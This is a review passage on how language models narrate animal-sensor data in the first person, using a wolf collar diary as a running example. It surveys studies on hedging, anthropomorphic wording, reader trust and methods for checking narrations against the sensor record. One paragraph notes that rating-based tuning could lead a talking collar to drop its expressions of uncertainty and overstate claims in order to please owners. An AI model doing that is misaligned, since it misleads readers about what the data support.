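| Behaviour across all versions | Answer-only instructions | "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
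| Never right, never expressed doubt | 36% | 4% |
| Never right, expressed doubt at least once | 2% | 32% |

The table shows that forbidding models to admit ignorance had hidden a good deal of doubt. It doesn't show that they admit ignorance reliably, because one expression of doubt among many attempts was enough to count in the last row. Permission to admit ignorance would be easy to add to a narrator's prompt, although a model playing a wolf may tend not to interrupt its story to do so.

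### Passing on a doubt that software has measured

A classifier can output its uncertainty as a number, such as "hunting, 0.7", so that the language model only has to put it into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested this with simulated predictions about events such as floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights. Each prediction was a list of 100 probabilities. Nine models chose one term for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was. The score, from 0 to 1, measured whether stronger terms went with higher values, with a deduction for terms a model never used.

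GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its words were close to the probabilities that experts attach to them. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on the certainty of the prediction, and no model exceeded 0.40. Most models defaulted to phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the data. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help, so the low scores weren't due to arithmetic.

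The second result probably makes the models look worse than they are. Even the least precise predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have described none of them well, yet answers that avoided the phrase lost points. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the same answers against the spread of the predictions, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. A strong model can apparently turn "0.7" into "likely", but it is much less reliable at adding that the 0.7 is itself uncertain, as it would be if it came from a classifier trained on captive wolves.

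Developers could avoid the problem by having software choose the word from a fixed table. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, offer a way to build such a table for a particular model. They first took values for 115 expressions from human ratings, and in 7 of 8 tests these values gave some indication of which answers were wrong. Values learned from how often the model was right when it used each expression worked better. Learning them for a narrator would require past claims that someone had checked.

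None of these experiments used sensor data, and no published test appears to have measured how well language models express the uncertainty in it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues, 2025) estimates the uncertainty of software that recognises human activities from sensors. The system doesn't write any text, but it shows that the uncertainty estimates a narrator would need can be produced.

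### The wolf's night, with its doubts

The original narration used 28 words to say that the wolf was cold and hungry, walked 11 kilometres, swam the river at two and hunted until dawn for its pups. Suppose the developer has the model write several drafts, and some describe the five hours of activity as hunting and others as travelling. A version that keeps the wolf's voice but shows each doubt could read:

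> "My collar read about four below zero last night. At half past midnight I was on the east bank of the river, and at four I was on the west. The collar has no positions in between, so it can't show when I crossed or whether I swam. Straight lines between my positions over the whole day and night add up to 11 kilometres, but I seldom walk straight. I was active for about five hours, but my collar's data don't distinguish hunting from travelling, and my storyteller's drafts differ on which it was."

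The sentences about the temperature and the missing positions now attribute doubt about the sensor to the collar. The remark that hunting and travelling look alike expresses doubt about the inference. "My storyteller" is the language model, and the differences between its drafts show the model's own uncertainty. The text doesn't give a count of the drafts, because "hunting in 12 of 20" would look like a 60% chance that the wolf hunted, when it measures only how the model's output varies. The wolf never says "I think", because that would suggest a failing memory.

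The new version has 94 words, more than three times as many as the old one, and covers less. It leaves out the hunger and the pups because the record gives no basis for even a hedged claim about them. The wolf no longer wants anything and talks about its equipment like a technician. Hedges can also make a writer less credible, as *From Delays to Densities* (2024) notes, although readers trust descriptions of medical research more when they are hedged.

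A shorter version recovers some of the pace:

> "I crossed the river sometime between half past midnight and four, but my collar did not record the crossing. I covered 11 kilometres in a day and a night, probably more, and perhaps I hunted."

This version has 32 words, only four more than the original. It leaves out the model's own uncertainty, which is reasonable if the developer has resolved that uncertainty by checking the drafts against the record. But "perhaps I hunted" again makes the wolf sound as if it has forgotten what it did.

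The alternative is to put the doubts in a third-person note below the wolf's diary entry. The entry could read only "At half past midnight I was on the east bank of the river, and at four I was on the west", and the note could read "The collar recorded no positions between these times. The five hours of activity may include hunting." Readers can't mistake the note for the wolf's memory, and the diary can stay brief. Readers won't see the doubts if someone shares the diary without the note, so the diary should still not give a time for the crossing.

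## How readers decide what to believe

A hedge in the wolf's diary, or a note below it, is worth its space only if it changes what readers believe. Asking them how much they trust the text is a poor test of that, because trust can rise for measured and invented claims alike. It is more informative to have readers accept or reject each claim, and then subtract one acceptance rate from the other:

$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{supported}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{unsupported})$$

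Suppose two groups read about the same night, one in the third person and the other in the first. The figures are invented, and the average assumes equal numbers of both sorts of claim:

| Text | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Average | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The wolf ..." | 90% | 40% | 65% | 50 points |
| "I ..." | 92% | 60% | 76% | 32 points |

Readers rate the diary 11 points higher on trust than the report, but they are worse at telling its supported claims from its unsupported ones. If each text makes five supported and five unsupported claims, a reader of the diary accepts three of the unsupported ones and a reader of the report accepts two. Both readers accept almost the same number of supported claims.

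$D$ is zero both for someone who believes every word and for someone who dismisses the whole text. Psychologists would say it measures *discrimination*, and keep "calibration" for the match between confidence and accuracy. In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers distinguishes two gaps. The "calibration gap" is between what models know and what people think models know, and the "discrimination gap" is in how well people and models tell right answers from wrong ones. Reader calibration in the broad sense requires both discrimination and confidence that matches accuracy. Someone who is 99% sure of the river crossing and 80% sure of the pups discriminates between them but is far too sure of the pups.

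Few experiments report anything like $D$. Most ask participants to rate their trust. Those that record acceptance compare right answers with wrong ones, which differs slightly from $D$ because an unsupported claim may happen to be true.

### Describing a machine as if it had a mind

Much of the research concerns the words people use to describe AI systems. Critics worry that verbs such as "thinks" and "decides" lead readers to overestimate the software. Inie, Druga and colleagues tested this in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) with 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK. Participants saw eight pairs of fictional products, such as two tutoring apps. One product in each pair, selected at random, was described in human-like wording and the other was not. Participants chose the product they would sooner trust or the one they expected to give better output. On both questions,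 they picked the product with the human-like description 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

The results varied between some products, which the average does not show. When people chose for themselves, human-like wording helped recommendation systems and personal assistants, and hurt a legal adviser called Judy. The plain wording could also mislead. One description used "automatic pattern matching" instead of "artificial intelligence", and a participant who chose that product trusted it with data "more than any AI", apparently without realising that it was one. Instrument language in a sensor report might have a similar effect. "The collar recorded 5.1 hours of activity" may sound more exact than the collar is, though Inie and colleagues did not test this.

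In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 US participants answer questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages on language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like wording. On 12 of 13 outcomes, such as whether humans might lose control of AI, the data favoured no difference between the versions. The thirteenth was inconclusive. A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and became clearly more pessimistic about its effect on society. A single sitting was therefore long enough to change opinions, but human-like wording had little effect. Hou and colleagues also cite Dorsch and Deroy (2025), who studied the labels "trustworthy" and "reliable" for AI in cars and likewise found no overall effect on judgements of the product.

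These results suggest that a single "thinks" does little to mislead readers. They carry over poorly to a wolf's diary, because they measure opinions about a technology rather than judgments about whether a particular sentence is true.

In the first of two experiments in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 470 people watched either no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. The companion video raised the average rating for emotional capacities to 2.15, from 1.62 in the other groups, and for cognitive capacities to 5.00, from 4.47. But people who had seen the companion video trusted the models' output less (4.31) than people who had seen the tool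 video (4.77). Readers can therefore rate a speaker's mental capacities higher and still trust its statements less, so a rating of one is a bad substitute for a rating of the other.

In the second experiment, 604 new participants answered eight factual questions using prepared answers from a fictional model, half of them wrong. The videos made no difference to how often participants accepted the model's answers, which was 74% to 77% of the time in every group. Overall, they accepted 70.7% of its right answers and 79.7% of its wrong ones, a $D$ of minus 9 points that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues had picked questions that few people could answer, and suspect that some participants already held mistaken beliefs.

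Participants were much better at catching an answer that contradicted itself. One such answer stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there was completely banned. Participants accepted 85% of consistent answers and 62% of inconsistent ones. After the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%.

This finding probably does transfer to sensor narration, since readers need only the text to notice a contradiction. They should often notice one in a diary where the wolf sleeps all night and hunts until dawn. They have no such clue with the waiting pups, which fit everything else in the diary. A model that writes more coherent stories will give readers fewer contradictions to notice, whether or not it invents less.

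### When the speaker is a system

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 US adults put 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated language model. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and was otherwise the same. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them.

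Whether the system called itself "I" had no overall effect on how human-like, trustworthy or accurate it seemed. With "I", people rated answers about medication as more accurate and answers about careers as less accurate. The study's design gave no reason to expect this pattern, so it is safer to treat it as a finding to test further than as a rule about medical topics.

The voice had a more consistent effect. People who heard the answers as well as reading them rated the system as more human-like and its information as more accurate, though the words were identical. The effect on human-likeness was small, with a regression coefficient of 0.36 on a scale that ran to 25. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used the same two manipulations to compare 1,530 people from four generations in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*. According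 to the abstract published by Google Research, speech again raised both ratings in every generation, and "I" had no across-the-board effect. Because the set-up is so similar, the later paper is more useful as evidence about age than as independent confirmation.

An older experiment by Waytz and colleagues points the same way. As Cohn and colleagues summarise it, people who "drove" a self-driving car with a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice trusted it more than people whose car had no voice. The same car had both the name and the voice, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

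These results make speech a bigger worry than grammar for devices that talk aloud, such as the Shazam Band or the Talking Tree. Applying the results to these devices is a modest extrapolation, since the effect concerned how people hear information, not what the information was about. But the experiments measured how much people trusted the information, so they can't show whether a voice makes people believe false sentences more than true ones.

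### When the speaker is an animal

Cohn and colleagues' results don't show that "I" is harmless in a wolf's diary. In their study, "I" referred to a piece of software and appeared in a short opening phrase about what it had found. The wolf's diary uses "I" throughout to describe the wolf's own hunger and cold, and people ordinarily take a speaker's word about such feelings.

What readers believe also depends on what the subject is. When Chen and colleagues asked people about language models' physiological capacities, the average rating was 1.1 on the seven-point scale, near the bottom, and the companion video did not change it. Readers would disbelieve a chatbot that claimed to be hungry, but not a wolf that claimed the same, because they know wolves get hungry. The wolf's claim is plausible before anyone looks at the data, so readers have no reason to ask where it came from.

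That argument suggests that "I" could do more damage in an animal's voice than in a chatbot's, but none of the experiments described so far had an animal or a plant as the speaker. The 18-point loss in the example above was made up for illustration. The Tokyo robot's diary is a closer case, but it had no third-person version for comparison.

It would be useful for such a study to compare an animal with a tree. If readers accept "I was thirsty" far more readily from a wolf than from a chestnut tree, the subject's plausibility is affecting their judgment. Equal acceptance would make the pronoun or the style a more likely cause.

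### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested first-person doubt more directly in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who audited papers on hallucination.) They asked 404 US participants eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight. Half of the answers began with a phrase expressing doubt, which was first-person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for another (such as "It's not clear, but it seems"). Participants were free to look things up.

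Because the questions had only two possible answers, anyone who got a question wrong when the system was also wrong had ended up agreeing with it. The acceptance rates, and so $D$, therefore follow from the shares of correct final answers that Kim and colleagues report:

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
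| "It's not clear, but" | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |

The last row shows how often people who never saw the system's answers happened to give the same answers. This group did best, so even the most effective hedge undid only part of the harm caused by an unreliable system.

Hedging evidently helped people reject wrong answers without making them less likely to accept right ones. The advantage of first-person over impersonal hedges is less certain than it appears in the table. First-person hedges significantly raised overall accuracy, from 63.9% with no hedges to 72.8%, while impersonal hedges did not raise it significantly. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or in agreement with the system.

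Readers also seem to have reacted differently to impersonal and first-person hedges. An impersonal hedge cut agreement with the answer it was attached to from 84.7% to 70.9%. A first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure", cut it only from 79.5% to 73.4%, but people who saw these hedges were also warier of answers without one. They accepted about 56% of the wrong unhedged answers, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. First-person hedges apparently reduced trust in the system as a whole. They also made people less willing to use it, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges.

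That distinction is important for a narrator. If a wolf's diary is full of "I'm not sure", readers might doubt the river crossing as well as the pups, which would not improve $D$. An impersonal sentence about the missing fixes should limit their doubt to the hours it describes.

Participants' explanations of the hedges suggest that people use the pronoun to judge where the doubt comes from. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited a hard question or conflicting sources. In a wolf's first-person diary, a hedge would suggest to readers that the wolf's memory is uncertain.

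Kim and colleagues attached the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges could still prompt people to check elsewhere. In the first-person group, people based their final answer on their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the rest. But a reader who wonders whether the wolf swam has nowhere to check unless the sensor record is available. Without it, most of this benefit may vanish, and a random "perhaps" would simply lower belief in true and false claims alike.

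Kim and colleagues cite Oba and Berger's finding that, when people communicate with each other, first-person hedges such as "I feel like" persuade better than hedges such as "It feels like". This appears to contradict Kim and colleagues' own result, but they suggest that the first person strengthens whatever message it carries, whether a warning or a confident claim. If so, "I hunted until dawn" would be the riskiest sentence in the diary and "I may have hunted" among the safest. The experiment included no first-person expressions of confidence, so it did not test the more worrying possibility that the first person makes confident claims more convincing.

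### Hedges that carry information, and length that doesn't

Readers who can't check a claim need its hedging to match how uncertain it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all old models by now. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, though few had the expertise to judge for themselves.

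Since the estimates were graded, the researchers measured discrimination by the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. When a reader can only accept or reject, and ties count as half, it is another form of the same measure:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + D}{2}$$

Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, equivalent to a $D$ of about 18 to 20 points. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, or about 49 to 56 points. Much of the information in those probabilities about the models' mistakes therefore did not reach readers.

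Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write new explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three lengths. People were much more confident in an answer when the opening words expressed more certainty. The researchers then reanalysed the existing responses, without running a new experiment, and kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People's own final answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate, because they had little to put in place of an answer they doubted.

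This result applies to the wolf better than the medical result does, because it didn't depend on looking anything up. But it applies only if the narrator's hedges match how well the record supports each claim, which is hard to achieve because models' own confidence is a poor guide to that support.

People were more confident after reading long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than short ones (24 to 34), and least confident when they saw only a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But the additional text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

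The wolf's "because my pups were waiting" works like one of those explanations. It may make the hunt more believable by giving a reason for it, even though neither the hunt nor the reason is in the record. This extrapolates from exam and trivia questions to a story, but it is easy to test by deleting the clause. Length also complicates comparing the wolf's original diary with the much longer careful version, because readers might believe more of the careful version just because it is longer.

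Developers have a commercial reason to leave hedges out. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people rely heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers contain any marks of certainty, so a plain sentence does not make readers cautious. (These are not the Zhou and colleagues who tested captions for time series.) The same study found that the human ratings companies use to train models are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. A company that tunes its talking collar to please owners could train the hedges away, and its satisfaction scores would rise.

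### Showing readers the record

Showing readers the sensor data next to the diary seems an obvious remedy. The nearest evidence comes from translation, where a reader can compare an output with its source. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, told 306 participants that a system had translated an English text into Chinese and back, and showed them the source and result on the same screen. In fact, the researchers had prepared two versions of each result, an easy-to-read one that dropped much of the content and a more faithful one.

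With simple stories, readers rated the faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale, a medium effect. With passages from Marcus Aurelius, whose sentences averaged 72 words, the difference was only 0.02, even though the easy version of those passages had lost far more. Its word overlap with the source was 0.14, where 1 would mean the same vocabulary. Readers could see the evidence in both cases, but evidently used it only when it was easy to read.

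The comparison has weaknesses. Mao and colleagues collected ratings of the two versions in separate periods, so the groups may have differed in other ways. An overall rating also combines fidelity with style, so some readers of the philosophy may have noticed the losses and still preferred the easier version.

Still, the distinction between seeing a source and being able to use it fits the trouble that paid annotators had with the longer hotel descriptions. A spreadsheet of 42 GPS fixes would probably do as little for the wolf's readers as Marcus Aurelius did for these. Three lines might do more:

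> 00:30, east bank. No positions for three and a half hours. 04:00, west bank.

Readers can't tell from those lines that the swim is invented, but they can see that the lines contain no evidence for it. We don't yet know whether readers look for that evidence, though a developer could find out in an afternoon by testing two versions of a web page.

### Calling it a story

A label such as "A story inspired by collar data" would take even less effort. It would inform readers that some of the text is invented, and a diary can be defended as fiction only if they understand this. Older experiments on fiction give little reason to expect a label to make them understand it.

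Green and Brock (2000) had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a young girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs about the world agreed with the story. Labelling it as fact or as fiction generally made no difference. Marsh and Fazio (2006) gave students stories with factual errors in them and then a general knowledge test. Students repeated the errors on the test, and warning them that the stories might contain mistakes didn't help. They repeated fewer errors if they pressed a key whenever they noticed one while reading, but they still repeated some.

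Readers in both studies knew what fiction is, but they still didn't separate fact from invention as they read. These results are the closest thing to evidence on whether a reader who understands that wolves can't write will also doubt the swim. They suggest that many won't, but it is uncertain whether they apply to collar diaries. The stories in the studies were written by people and the beliefs concerned the world in general, whereas the claims in a collar diary are about one animal on one night. Naming the data source in the text may also make readers more alert, or more trusting.

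The key-press result is the more useful for design because it shows that the task given to readers matters. An app could let users tap any sentence of the diary to see the readings behind it, or "none" if there aren't any. Readers could then check each claim, and they would have a reason to do so if some sentences showed "none".

### Asking the right question

A study of how readers interpret first-person sensor texts would need more specific questions than "Do you trust this?" For each claim, readers could say whether the collar's data showed it, the writer inferred it, or the writer made it up for the story. A reader who chooses the third answer for the pups in the wolf's diary has not been misled. A true-or-false question would miss this, because a reader might suspect that the writer invented the pups and still think the wolf probably has some.

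The study could reuse texts from the four-prompt experiment on personas, with some rewritten so that only the pronoun differs. Random groups of readers would see "I" or "the wolf", with or without the label, and with or without the three-line record. Readers who chose the first answer would count as accepting the claim, and $D$ would be the difference in how often they accepted supported and unsupported claims.

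The number of readers needed depends on how small an effect the study should be able to detect. Suppose each reader judges ten claims of each sort, and readers' underlying ability to discriminate varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50 points to 32, as in the invented example, the study would need about 35 readers per group. For a drop of 5 points, it would need about 450 per group. The texts should also cover several nights and several animals, because a result from one diary might depend on how believable its pups are.

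## Checking a narrator against its record

Readers rarely have the data to tell measured claims from invented ones, so most of the checking falls to developers. Hand-written rules determined what the software could claim in *Blogging Birds*, a series of weekly posts about Scottish red kites. The researchers published a sample of those rules, so we can see where the software went from reporting measurements to guessing. The posts are in the third person, but they give each bird a name and a good deal of personality.

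### From a few positions a day to earthworms

The kites' solar-powered tags recorded up to six positions a day in summer, at most four in spring and autumn, and an occasional one in winter. Software looked up the habitat, nearby lochs and roads, place names and weather for each position. One line of the resulting data places a kite near Torness at ten on a Friday morning, on rough grassland in heavy rain. *Tag2Blog* (Ponnamperuma, Siddharthan and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier version of the system that took the weather from the nearest station, so any rain in its data was measured at the station and only presumably fell where the bird was.

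Rules then converted these lines into behaviour. There were 26 for movement, 33 for foraging and 6 for social behaviour such as roosting. The earthworm rule sets the bird's prey to "earthworms" if the habitat is any kind of grassland and the current or previous weather is heavy rain. It includes no probability. Another rule sets the prey to "roadkill" whenever a road is nearby.

The software listed every behaviour that fitted the data, then chose which to mention. It prioritised movement over food, and preferred foraging behaviours it had rarely mentioned before. This kept the posts varied, but the kite wasn't necessarily eating the food the software chose.

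The researchers acknowledge that the foraging and social behaviours, which account for 39 of the 65 rules, are "only imagined to have taken place". They justified this by saying the posts were meant to teach people about kites and win support for reintroducing them. Staff at the bird charity RSPB knew the limits of the tags and accepted imaginative interpretations that were ecologically plausible.

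Ponnamperuma and colleagues drew on expert interviews and sample posts to make the narratives plausible. In one sample, an ecologist working from the data wrote that rain "must have brought up earthworms" where a kite was on farmland. The researchers turned this remark into a rule that a kite on farmland after rain is probably eating earthworms. The rule generalises one expert's guess, because the tag could not record what the kite ate. They also found that ecologists knew little about what red kites eat in Scotland.

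Ponnamperuma and colleagues had five people (a social scientist, a public engagement officer, an English teacher and two pupils aged 14 and 16) rate the "ecological soundness" of three texts about the same week. They gave the text with inferred behaviour 4.0 out of 5, and gave 3.8 to both a plain account of the movements and a version edited by an ecologist. These scores measure how sound the texts seemed to outsiders, not their actual soundness.

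The wording also varied more than the evidence did. In the sample posts that accompany *Blogging Birds*, one kite is "maybe feeding on insects and worms" in one place and "must have been feasting" on them in another. Another kite "has been observed feeding mainly on acid grassland and farmland", although a satellite tag can't detect feeding.

Still, the rules have a big advantage over a language model's guesses because they are written down. They are the background knowledge $B$ in $R \cup B \models c$, so a biologist can dispute the earthworm rule and a programmer can delete it. When the language model gave the invented wolf pups, it left no written rule that anyone could find and correct.

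### What the kites' readers preferred

Twelve master's students in ecology received the same enriched data and a page of facts about kites, and each wrote posts about three weeks. Then 142 undergraduates, who were also shown a map of the bird's positions, compared the students' posts with the computer's. They preferred the computer's post in 238 comparisons and the student's in 153. The computer did best on weeks when the bird had travelled widely.

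In a second comparison, another 27 students compared the full posts with versions that left out the ecological interpretation. They preferred the full posts by 61 to 20. The preference was strongest, at 23 to 4, for weeks when the bird had hardly moved and there was little to report from the tag data. The students also rated the full posts as more informative, even though much of the additional information was imagined.

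Even the stripped-down version wasn't purely factual. The example printed in *Blogging Birds* opens with the claim that a kite called Wyvis "had enough of the area around Teavarran".

One of the master's students wrote a post as the bird, in which a kite called Moray has a long chat with another kite about "Red Kite Gossip". Five of the six readers preferred the computer's version. One reader called the bird's point of view "more fun", while another complained that the post did not give accurate information about the journey. The student was among the lowest-rated writers, so the bird's voice may not be why readers preferred the computer's version.

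### Working out the facts before writing

In a more recent approach, software draws the inferences and a language model only rewrites them. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, used an *ontology*, a formal description of the kinds of things in some domain and the relations between them. Their robot worked with a person to inspect trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives, and left a case to the person when it was unsure. They recorded 18 runs and turned the logs into explanations in four steps:

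1. Software calculates how long each run took, how many inspections it involved and how often the robot was unsure, which the researchers call the run's cost.
2. Logical rules compare the runs and classify them. A value is typical if it lies in the narrowest range that covers at least 68% of the runs, here 13 of the 18. A run is typical only if all three of its values are.
3. An algorithm collects the stored facts about two runs and joins them with words such as "and" or "while".
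4. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, rewrites the result in fewer and simpler words, with an instruction to keep the meaning.

Up to the third step, every statement follows from the log and the rules, whereas RONAR has a language model infer the reasons for what happened. The rewriting was also clearly needed, since it cut the most detailed texts from an average of 1,789 words to 132 across all 153 pairs of runs.

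But the final step is the one where a language model could add or change a claim, and the test of that step was weak. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in the two texts, and the most detailed texts averaged a similarity of 0.79 out of 1. "Run A was cheaper than run B" and "Run B was cheaper than run A" would score 1 even though they contradict each other, because they contain the same words. In the example the researchers print, the model kept all six figures and invented nothing. They recommend that users of the method inspect its explanations.

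The second step could be useful for a wolf. With a month of collar data, software could establish that the wolf was active longer one night than on most others, and the narrator could say "I was busier than usual" without inventing a reason. Comparing distances would need more care, because the measured total tends to be longer on nights with more location fixes.

### Having the model write the program

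A language model can also write a generator that produces the texts without a model. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, gave Llama 3 70B sets of facts from WebNLG with their human-written sentences. For each example that existing rules didn't cover, the model wrote a short Python rule to produce the sentence. The system ran the rule, accepted it if the output was within five character changes of the original, and otherwise sent it back for correction. This produced 3,408 rules in just under seven hours. The researchers added about 110,000 more from examples the model had made up.

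In a sample of 75 texts, 13% of the program's outputs contained facts that the data didn't support. The figure was 7% when the same model wrote the texts directly, and 33% for BART, an older model fine-tuned on the data. Warczyński and colleagues suspect that some of the program's errors came from the made-up examples. A mistake in a rule recurs whenever the rule applies, but correcting the rule once removes the mistake for good. A programmer took about three minutes to fix each of five faulty outputs.

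The follow-up by Lango and Dušek (2025), *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, did better. Separate copies of a language model wrote tests, designed a program, coded it and diagnosed failures, until the program passed every test or they reached a limit on attempts. The copies were given no human-written sentences. Annotators found no hallucinations in 100 texts from the best program. When Llama 3.3 wrote the texts directly, 5% had major hallucinations and 7% had minor ones. The program and Llama 3.3 each left out facts in 6% of texts.

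A count of zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Llama 3.3 judged the whole test set and flagged unsupported additions in 2.9% of the program's texts and 4.4% of its own. The difference was much greater on a test set from the GEM 2024 shared task, a competition for text generators, in which swapped names made the facts false. Llama flagged additions in 7% of the program's texts and 21% of its own on that set. Unlike Llama, the program can't draw on training text about the real people and places. Similarly, a fixed program for wolf diaries would have no wolf stories to draw on while it ran.

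Tracing a word to its source is also easy. Lango and Dušek highlighted a random word in each of 25 texts and asked two software engineers to find the line of code that produced it. They always succeeded, in 9.6 seconds on average. Mistakes are easy to spot in readable rules, too. As printed, the *Blogging Birds* rule for detecting a change of home range compares the week's first position with itself, so it could never apply. This is probably a misprint, since the posts do report such changes.

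The drawbacks are rigidity and monotony. Some of the generated programs failed on new datasets because of unfamiliar date formats. A diary from a fixed program would also soon become repetitive, and if a developer wrote "I was hungry" into a template, that claim would appear in the wolf's diary every night.

### Turning a claim into code

In executable verification, the model writes its claims first, and each one is then tested by running code. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, had four open models each write 20 statements about each of 100 small invented tables, such as "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired." The same model then wrote a Python function to test each statement. It had access to the column names but not the values, so it couldn't tailor the test to the answer. When run on the table, the function returned true or false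 with a short reason.

A narrator that mentions only what its sensors measure can still be wrong about half the time. Between 96% and 100% of the statements referred only to things in the table, but the share that passed as true was much lower for the weaker models, at 49% for Llama 3.1 8B and 71% for its 70B version, compared with 87% and 94% for the two gpt-oss models.

People then judged 2,400 of the statements and agreed with the code on 91.2% of them. In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the code had rejected a true statement, sometimes because it treated "most" as "all". Eida and colleagues conclude that the accuracy scores are, if anything, too low, which is right for the overall scores. The published percentages imply that the code rejected about 9% of the true statements and passed about 8% of the false ones, so it made more errors on true statements mainly because there were more of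 them.

The check is still very useful as a filter. Before the check, about 20% of the statements were false, compared with about 2% of those that passed it. But the tables had only 15 rows and no gaps, and some dropped out because a model failed to produce usable statements or code.

Even when a model calculates before it writes, its sentences can mislead. *Thesis Proposal* (Onderková, 2026) describes a system in which a model suggests something to look for in a table, writes a database query, and bases its sentence on the result. The system made fewer incorrect statements than direct prompting but more misleading ones, so the overall quality was about the same. A true statement can mislead by implying a contrast that doesn't exist, as "Alice has two cookies" does if Bob also has two. "I was active for five hours" could do the same in a wolf's diary if the wolf is active for five hours every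 day.

### Two claims from the wolf's night

The wolf's "I walked 11 kilometres" is easy to turn into code. If `distance_km` gives the straight-line distance between two positions, a checker could run this:

```python
def walked_11_km(fixes):
    total = sum(distance_km(a, b) for a, b in zip(fixes, fixes[1:]))
    return round(total) == 11
```

For all 42 fixes, the total is 11.2 and the function returns true. But the fixes cover 24 hours, and the diary is about "last night". The night's fixes alone will give a smaller total unless the wolf stayed still all day, and the claim will probably fail. The result depends on which fixes the checker selects, so someone has to check that selection too.

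The function also has the same straight-line bias as the original calculation, so it can confirm that the narrator copied the figure correctly, but not that the wolf walked about 11 kilometres. Testing `total >= 11` would suit the more careful claim "at least 11 kilometres".

"Because my pups were waiting" claims that the wolf has pups, that they were waiting, and that this is why it hunted. The record has fields for time, position, activity and air temperature, and none of them bears on these claims. A checker limited to true and false would therefore give a misleading answer. Returning false would make an unsupported claim look like a contradiction, and the checker might return true if it used the activity reading as a stand-in for hunting for pups. A checker for sensor narrations needs a third answer, "no field", which corresponds to the label "unsupported".

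The developer then has to cut the clause, hedge it or mark it as invention. Cutting it is simplest. Marking it keeps the story, as long as readers notice the mark. One night's data don't justify a hedge, but several weeks of location fixes might. If they showed the wolf returning to the same hillside every day in May, and a biologist supplied a rule about what such visits usually mean, "I keep coming back to this hillside, perhaps to a den" would be a reasonable sentence, though it would still not explain the hunt.

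### When the record itself is wrong

A false claim can pass every check if it matches a wrong label. In *Automated data analysis to rapidly derive and communicate ecological insights*, van der Wal, Zeng and colleagues (2015) used software to label the kites' positions as excursions if they were more than 30 kilometres from the nest and the bird was moving fast and fairly directly towards or away from the nest. Because the data were sparse, the software also relabelled up to three positions in a row as excursions if they lay between two excursion positions. They chose the speed limits after exploring the data and judged the labels by looking at plots, where the labels seemed right for most of the outlying positions.

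These are sensible choices for mapping where kites live. But if a diary claims "I was still travelling at noon" and the noon position was relabelled, a checker will pass the claim based on the label, even if the bird was sitting in a tree.

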